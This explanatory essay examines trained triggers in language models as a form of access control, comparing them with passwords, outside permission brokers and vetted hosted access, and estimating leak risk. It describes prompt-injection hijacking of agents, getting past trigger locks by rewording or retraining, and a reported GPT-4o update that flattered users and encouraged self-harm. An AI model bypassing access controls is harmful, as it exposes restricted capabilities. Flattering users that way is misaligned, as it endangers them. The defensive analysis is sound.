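A password system normally has a separate program that checks the password before giving access. That program can count attempts, record who logged in and refuse passwords the owner has cancelled. A model with a trained trigger has no separate check, because the same weights contain both the learned response to the trigger and the knowledge it is supposed to protect. An attacker can sometimes get that knowledge without the trigger by rewording a request, which wouldn't work against a properly written login program.

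*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) makes this separation its central requirement for AI agents. An attacker may be able to control the model by hiding instructions in something it reads, and Dantuluri and Sundi write that "if the model gates access, a hijacked model grants access." They therefore argue that software outside the model must decide what the agent may do.

Researchers built a small program, called a broker, that checks a signed permission before each action. They compared it with a basic agent system in which the model made the decision and passed the same broad credential to every other agent it used. The broker blocked the attacks in all four scenarios, while the basic system failed in all four.

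They also simulated 2,000 cases in which an attacker took over an agent that was working on part of a larger task. The attacker could perform all 8,100 actions in the simulated environment with the shared credential, but only 1.5 on average with the broker, because each permission covered only the agent's part of the task. Checking a permission took about 2.6 millionths of a second, so speed is not a good reason to leave the decision to the model.

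Dantuluri and Sundi work for a company that sells a product based on the same principles, and they designed both the basic system and the attacks. The broker rejected all 200,000 forged permissions they tried, but this is weak evidence because random or altered signatures should almost never work. A stolen permission did work when the attacker could also impersonate the agent it belonged to. The case for an outside check depends little on these numbers, because it follows from attackers' ability to manipulate the model.

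An outside check is easier to apply to an agent's actions than to a model's knowledge. A broker can stop an agent from sending money because the payment system is separate from the model. But if restricted medical knowledge is in the weights, a user allowed to ask general questions may get the model to reveal it. The server needs to keep that knowledge in a separate model or adapter and load it only for authorised users, or at least check the answers before sending them.

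A distributed copy of a model is more like an encrypted file than a password login, because no server limits how many guesses the holder can make. Good encryption stays secure anyway because there is no practical shortcut, but the holder of a model can get around even the longest trigger by retraining the model.

Encrypting the whole model would protect it from someone who stole the file without the key. But an authorised holder has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and can then copy them. Secure hardware could prevent this copying and also limit attempts, as a bank card's chip does when it locks the card after several wrong PINs. This would restore some of the separation that a password system has, if the model fits in the hardware and nobody breaks into it.

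| Rule | Purpose | Hosted model | Distributed copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely only on the secrecy of a key that can change | Stay secure when attackers know the method | Partly: the owner can change the key, but some attacks don't need it | No: existing copies keep accepting the old key |
| Use a long random key and reject known ones | Prevent guessing | Yes | Yes, but retraining avoids the need to guess |
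| Check the whole key | Reject near misses | Yes, if ordinary code checks it; otherwise the owner has to train and test for this | Only if the holder can't remove or alter the check |
| Limit failed attempts | Stop repeated guessing | Yes, if the key has its own field | No, unless secure hardware counts attempts |
| Store only a salted hash | Make a stolen password file less useful | Yes for users' passwords; no for the trained trigger | No for a trained trigger |
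| Set a limited lifetime for keys | Limit damage from unnoticed leaks | Yes, if replacement is cheap and reliable | Only for later versions |
| Revoke a key after a leak | End the thief's access | Yes | No |
| Plant decoys | Detect theft | Yes, on the server | Mostly no: the holder can test keys in private |
| Give each device or copy its own key | Stop one leak from opening the rest | Yes, through separate user accounts | Yes, if keys don't work on other copies and nobody publishes an opened one |
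| Check permission outside the model | Keep control even if someone manipulates the model | Yes | Only with secure hardware or a service that the owner controls |

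## How much remaining risk is acceptable?

An owner who follows every applicable rule will still face some risk. Security managers call the risk that remains after protective measures are in place residual risk, and deciding to live with it is risk acceptance. In NIST's risk-management guidance, acceptance is one of several possible responses. An organisation can also avoid a risk, reduce it, or pass some of it to someone else, for example by buying insurance. Acceptance is appropriate when the remaining risk is no larger than the organisation has decided it can tolerate.

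An owner needs some idea of how large the remaining risk is before deciding whether to accept it. An owner who has never tested the trigger against near misses or adversarial prompts doesn't have that information, and so can't meaningfully accept the risk.

### The argument from passwords

Passwords often leak, and nearly every organisation still uses them. A model's owner could therefore argue that a trigger doesn't have to be leak-proof either. *Pushing on String* (Florêncio, Herley and van Oorschot, 2016) argues that attackers will always record some users' keystrokes and trick others with fake emails, so a network that can't tolerate a few stolen passwords can't function.

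Large websites cope with leaked passwords by combining the password with many other signals to judge whether a login is genuine, according to *Passwords and the Evolution of Imperfect Authentication* (Bonneau, van Oorschot and colleagues, 2016). For instance, a correct password might not be enough if the login comes from an unfamiliar country. The aim is to reduce harm at an acceptable cost, and a password can contribute to that even if it sometimes leaks.

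For the comparison to justify a leaky trigger, four things have to be true:

1. A leak can cause only a limited loss.
2. The owner will notice misuse.
3. The owner can then cut off access.
4. Better protection would cost more than the losses it prevented.

An online bank usually meets the first three conditions. It can cap transfers, spot strange payments and freeze an account. Whether a model's owner meets them depends on what the trigger protects and who has the weights.

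### Where stronger passwords stop paying

There is good evidence that better protection can cost more than it saves. Florêncio, Herley and van Oorschot found that a company often gains nothing by making its employees choose passwords that are harder to guess.

They consider two kinds of guessing. In an online attack, the attacker submits guesses to the real login page, and a password that can withstand about a million guesses ($10^6$) is probably safe. In an offline attack, the attacker tests guesses against a stolen password file. Suppose they have 1,000 graphics processors, each making 10 billion guesses a second, and spend four months (about $10^7$ seconds) on a million accounts. The number of guesses per account is then

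$$\frac{10^3\times10^{10}\times10^7}{10^6}=10^{14}$$

A password that withstands a billion guesses is no safer in practice than one that withstands a million, because both survive an online attack and fall to an offline one. Florêncio and colleagues call the range where extra strength makes no difference a "don't care" region.

Password strength can also be wasted because an attacker doesn't need every account. Someone who has taken over enough accounts on a company network can reach nearly everything, and further passwords add little. Florêncio and colleagues suggest that this happens by the time 10% of accounts have fallen, and probably much sooner. The 10% is a judgement rather than a measurement, but they cite cases that support it. On one corporate network of more than 100,000 machines, 98.1% of the machines could each be used to compromise 1,000 others. The 2011 attack on the security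 company RSA began with emails to two small groups of employees and ended with RSA recalling all its SecurID login tokens.

Strict password rules don't get a company past these thresholds. Carnegie Mellon University required at least eight characters of four different types, yet 48% of its passwords could still be guessed within $10^{14}$ attempts. A comparison of eight sets of password rules found that none kept the share of guessed passwords below 10%, even at $10^{11}$ guesses. Florêncio and colleagues conclude that companies should stop asking users to make this effort. They recommend blocklists, limits on guessing, and slow hashing, or special hardware that makes a stolen password file useless.

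Much of this carries over to triggers. A random ten-token key is already beyond guessing, so making it longer would gain nothing. The same three researchers had earlier pointed out, in *An Administrator's Guide to Internet Password Research* (2014), that strength beyond the online threshold is also useless at a site that stores readable passwords, because a thief who takes the file can read them. Extra strength in a trigger is equally useless if the server keeps a readable copy of it.

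The 10% figure doesn't apply to a shared trigger, because the first leak gives the attacker everything the trigger unlocks. If 200 people share a trigger, one careless person (0.5% of the users) is enough to leak it, and persuading the other 199 to be more careful then helps very little.

### A formula for expected loss

A simple estimate of the average loss per year is

$$E=p\times n\times(L_0+rT)$$

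Here $p$ is the chance of a leak in a year, $n$ is the number of copies that a leak exposes, and $L_0$ is the immediate loss per copy. The loss then grows by $r$ a day for $T$ days, until the owner notices the leak and cuts off access. If several leaks a year are likely, $p$ should be the expected number of leaks. The owner can't cut off access to a distributed copy, so $T$ is then the number of days until the protected material is no longer useful.

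The table applies this to three cases. All the figures are invented, and only the comparison between them matters.

| | Hosted model, professional knowledge | Fingerprint in released weights | Dangerous ability in released weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks a year | 2 | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| Copies that matter | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Loss per copy | $20,000, plus $500 a day for 32 days | $50,000 a year for two years | $10,000 in 99% of leaks, $10 billion in 1% |
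| Expected loss a year | $72,000 | $20,000 | $63 million |

**A hosted model that restricts professional knowledge.** In the earlier example, 200 users share one key, which leaks about twice a year. Suppose investigating each leak and sending everyone a new key costs $20,000. Misuse costs another $500 a day for the 30 days it takes to notice the leak and the two days it takes to change the key.

The first three conditions hold reasonably well here, as long as the knowledge isn't very dangerous, but the fourth does not. If users log in and the server adds the trigger for them, a thief has to steal an account, and the owner can cancel that account without affecting other users. If two thieves a year each get ten days of use, the expected loss falls to $10,000 a year. A login system is therefore worth buying at any price below $62,000 a year, and one for 200 users should cost far less.

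The formula counts only leaks, which leaves out most of the problem for a lock as weak as SudoLM's. In Li and Kim's tests of the medical lock, attackers without the key got answers to restricted questions about half as often as legitimate users did. If the harm is also half as large, bypasses cost $250 a day, or about $91,000 a year, more than leaks do. A login wouldn't reduce this cost unless the server also kept the restricted knowledge out of the model that everyone else uses.

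Suppose a publisher releases a model's weights with a fingerprint in them, and four companies sell the model without a licence. The publisher could use the fingerprint to recover $50,000 a year from each company. If the trigger leaks, the companies can hide the evidence for the two years the model still has commercial value.

Two conditions fail, because the publisher can't install a new fingerprint in copies that other people hold, and it may not notice the leak. A company that filters out the secret query looks just like one that never copied the model. But the publisher can't lose more than the fees it would have recovered. If two of the four companies would have defeated the fingerprint anyway, as a dishonest host often can, the leak costs half as much.

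A publisher can sensibly accept this risk, because a fingerprint takes little time to install and a leak leaves the publisher roughly where it would have been without the fingerprint. Relying on the fingerprint as the only evidence of ownership would be a mistake.

**A dangerous ability in released weights.** In the earlier example, 1,000 copies with separate keys had a 63% chance of at least one leak a year. Assume that somebody publishes the first unlocked copy, so later leaks add no further harm. Assume also that publication usually does little damage, but that one time in a hundred somebody uses the ability to cause $10 billion of damage.

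None of the four conditions holds. The possible loss is enormous, and the owner can't monitor how people use their copies or take the copies back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates the last point by contrasting two OpenAI releases. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outside tests found that an April 2025 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published and which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

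Better protection may also be a small burden compared with the possible loss. A developer can try to keep a dangerous ability out of a model by removing the relevant material from the training data. If this works, a leaked trigger can't unlock the ability because the model doesn't have it. Casper and colleagues cite one filtering method that used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. Filtering has greatly reduced models' knowledge of some biological risks, but one attempt on gpt-oss didn't work, and it is unclear whether filtering can separate attacking computer systems from defending them.

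The 63% is probably too low, because anyone who holds a copy can also retrain it without any key. According to Casper and colleagues, developers who release weights can only hope to make this difficult.

### Why an average is a poor guide to rare disasters

No single year would bring the expected loss of $63 million. In more than 99 years out of 100, the loss would be $10,000 or nothing, and in the rest it would be $10 billion.

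Average loss is a good basis for planning when losses are small and frequent. A payment company that suffers thousands of minor frauds can predict next year's total fairly accurately and include it in its prices. It can't budget this way for a single disaster, which could bankrupt it before better years make up the loss.

The expected loss also depends almost entirely on the chance that a leak leads to disaster, which is the number the owner knows least about. If that chance is 0.1% instead of 1%, the expected loss falls to about $6 million. If it is 10%, the expected loss rises to about $630 million. Owners can't learn from experience which figure is right, because even 100 leaks without a disaster would rule out only a chance above about 3%, and each of those leaks would risk a disaster.

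A company worth $1 billion can't lose more than $1 billion, so its own expected loss in this example is about $6 million, a tenth of the total. People outside the company bear the rest. A company may be entitled to risk its own money, but it isn't obvious that it can accept this risk on other people's behalf.

It makes more sense to limit the chance of the worst outcome. Suppose regulators would tolerate a 1 in 100,000 chance of the $10 billion disaster each year. Since one leak in a hundred leads to disaster, the yearly chance of any leak would have to stay below 0.1%. With 1,000 holders, each holder's yearly chance of leaking the key would have to be below one in a million. Showing this from experience would take about 3 million holder-years without a leak, which is impossible. An owner who can't meet the limit should keep the ability out of the released weights, even if the average loss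 looks low.

### Are triggers a security control at all?

Researchers who work on protective triggers disagree about how much to trust them. In *Backdoor4Good*, Li and colleagues argue that whether a backdoor is good or bad depends on who installs it and how they govern its use. They see triggers as an inspectable way to control a model. An owner can add a refusal mode or a restricted role as a separate module, switch it on with a label, and check that it works. They present this as an addition to ordinary safety training and a lightweight way to give different users different permissions.

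This argument is fair for some of their uses. A label that puts a model into a stricter safety mode is easy to understand and test, and nobody gains much by stealing it. The same argument is weaker for access control. Li and colleagues say that beneficial triggers are typically transparent and meaningful, which makes them easy to audit, but a trigger that unlocks restricted knowledge has to be secret, so it can't be a readable label. They also allow the test for the trigger to be a simple text match. If an ordinary program does the matching, the owner has a conventional access check, and the trained link no longer controls access.

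Li and Kim want researchers to drop the term "positive backdoor" because it suggests that good intentions make a method safe. They propose the neutral name "secret alignment". Above all, they want people to presume that such protection is insecure until it has passed strict, standard tests. A trigger might work on one benchmark and then fail after an update or under attack, as several did in their tests.

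Their presumption rightly puts the burden of proof on owners, who should show that a trigger works if they offer it as protection. But it limits only what owners may claim, so they can still use an untested trigger where failure would do little harm. Where failure would do serious harm, passing the tests wouldn't be enough, because a test covers only the attacks that somebody thought of. An owner therefore needs to decide how much testing is enough based on the possible loss.

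Others would skip model-level triggers and rely on cryptography, secure hardware and monitoring, which can give stronger guarantees. Li and Kim don't really dispute this, but they reply that owners will sometimes choose triggers anyway because they are cheaper or easier to fit into an existing system, and that somebody should then test them properly. They also note that cryptographic protection is still costly and complicated to apply to models of this size.

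That reply is weakest for hosted models, where an ordinary account check is easy to add and controls access as well as a trigger would. It is stronger for fingerprints, because no login or monitoring system can identify a copy that has left the owner's servers, so without an imperfect fingerprint the owner may have no evidence.

### Vetted access to a hosted model

An owner can restrict a dangerous ability without giving users a secret string to type. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers the same underlying model as two products, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

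Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access for security professionals, who get "reduced blocking classifiers". Classifiers are programs that recognise risky requests and block them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a less capable model answered queries on some topics in place of Fable 5, which was released in June 2026. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, including some with harmless requests.

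Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (October 2026) covers each of the conditions that make leaky passwords tolerable. Applicants must verify their identity, describe their security work and confirm that they have certain protections in place. Anthropic ties the permission to an account and can narrow or withdraw it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company also keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default to look for misuse, although some customers are exempt.

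The rules also limit how long a stolen credential is useful. Until December 15, 2026, API keys for the lowest level of access expire every seven days. After that date, customers at this level must replace these keys with a phishing-resistant login method. If a key is equally likely to leak at any point in the week, a thief gets three and a half days of use on average, even if nobody notices the theft. At the $500 a day assumed earlier, that comes to $1,750, compared with $16,000 for a shared trigger that takes 32 days to replace.

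Vetting can delay or exclude legitimate users. Anthropic aims to answer applications within seven business days, and it may turn down an organisation whose identity or work it can't confirm. Its generally available models still help with tasks such as reviewing code for security flaws, but they may interrupt legitimate work such as analysing malware. In other fields, the safeguards can have little effect on ordinary users. On a benchmark of scientific work by AI agents, Anthropic reports 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, and attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards activate.

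The owner of a hosted model can also switch it off for everyone. Anthropic announced that Mythos 5 had become unavailable, and later that it had restored access for a set of US organisations after the US government lifted export controls and gave its approval.

A vetted customer can still misuse the model or lose control of an account, and an outsider might word a request so that Fable's safeguards miss it. Monitoring use and revoking access can shorten such misuse but can't undo it, and they would be useless against someone who stole the weights and ran the model elsewhere.
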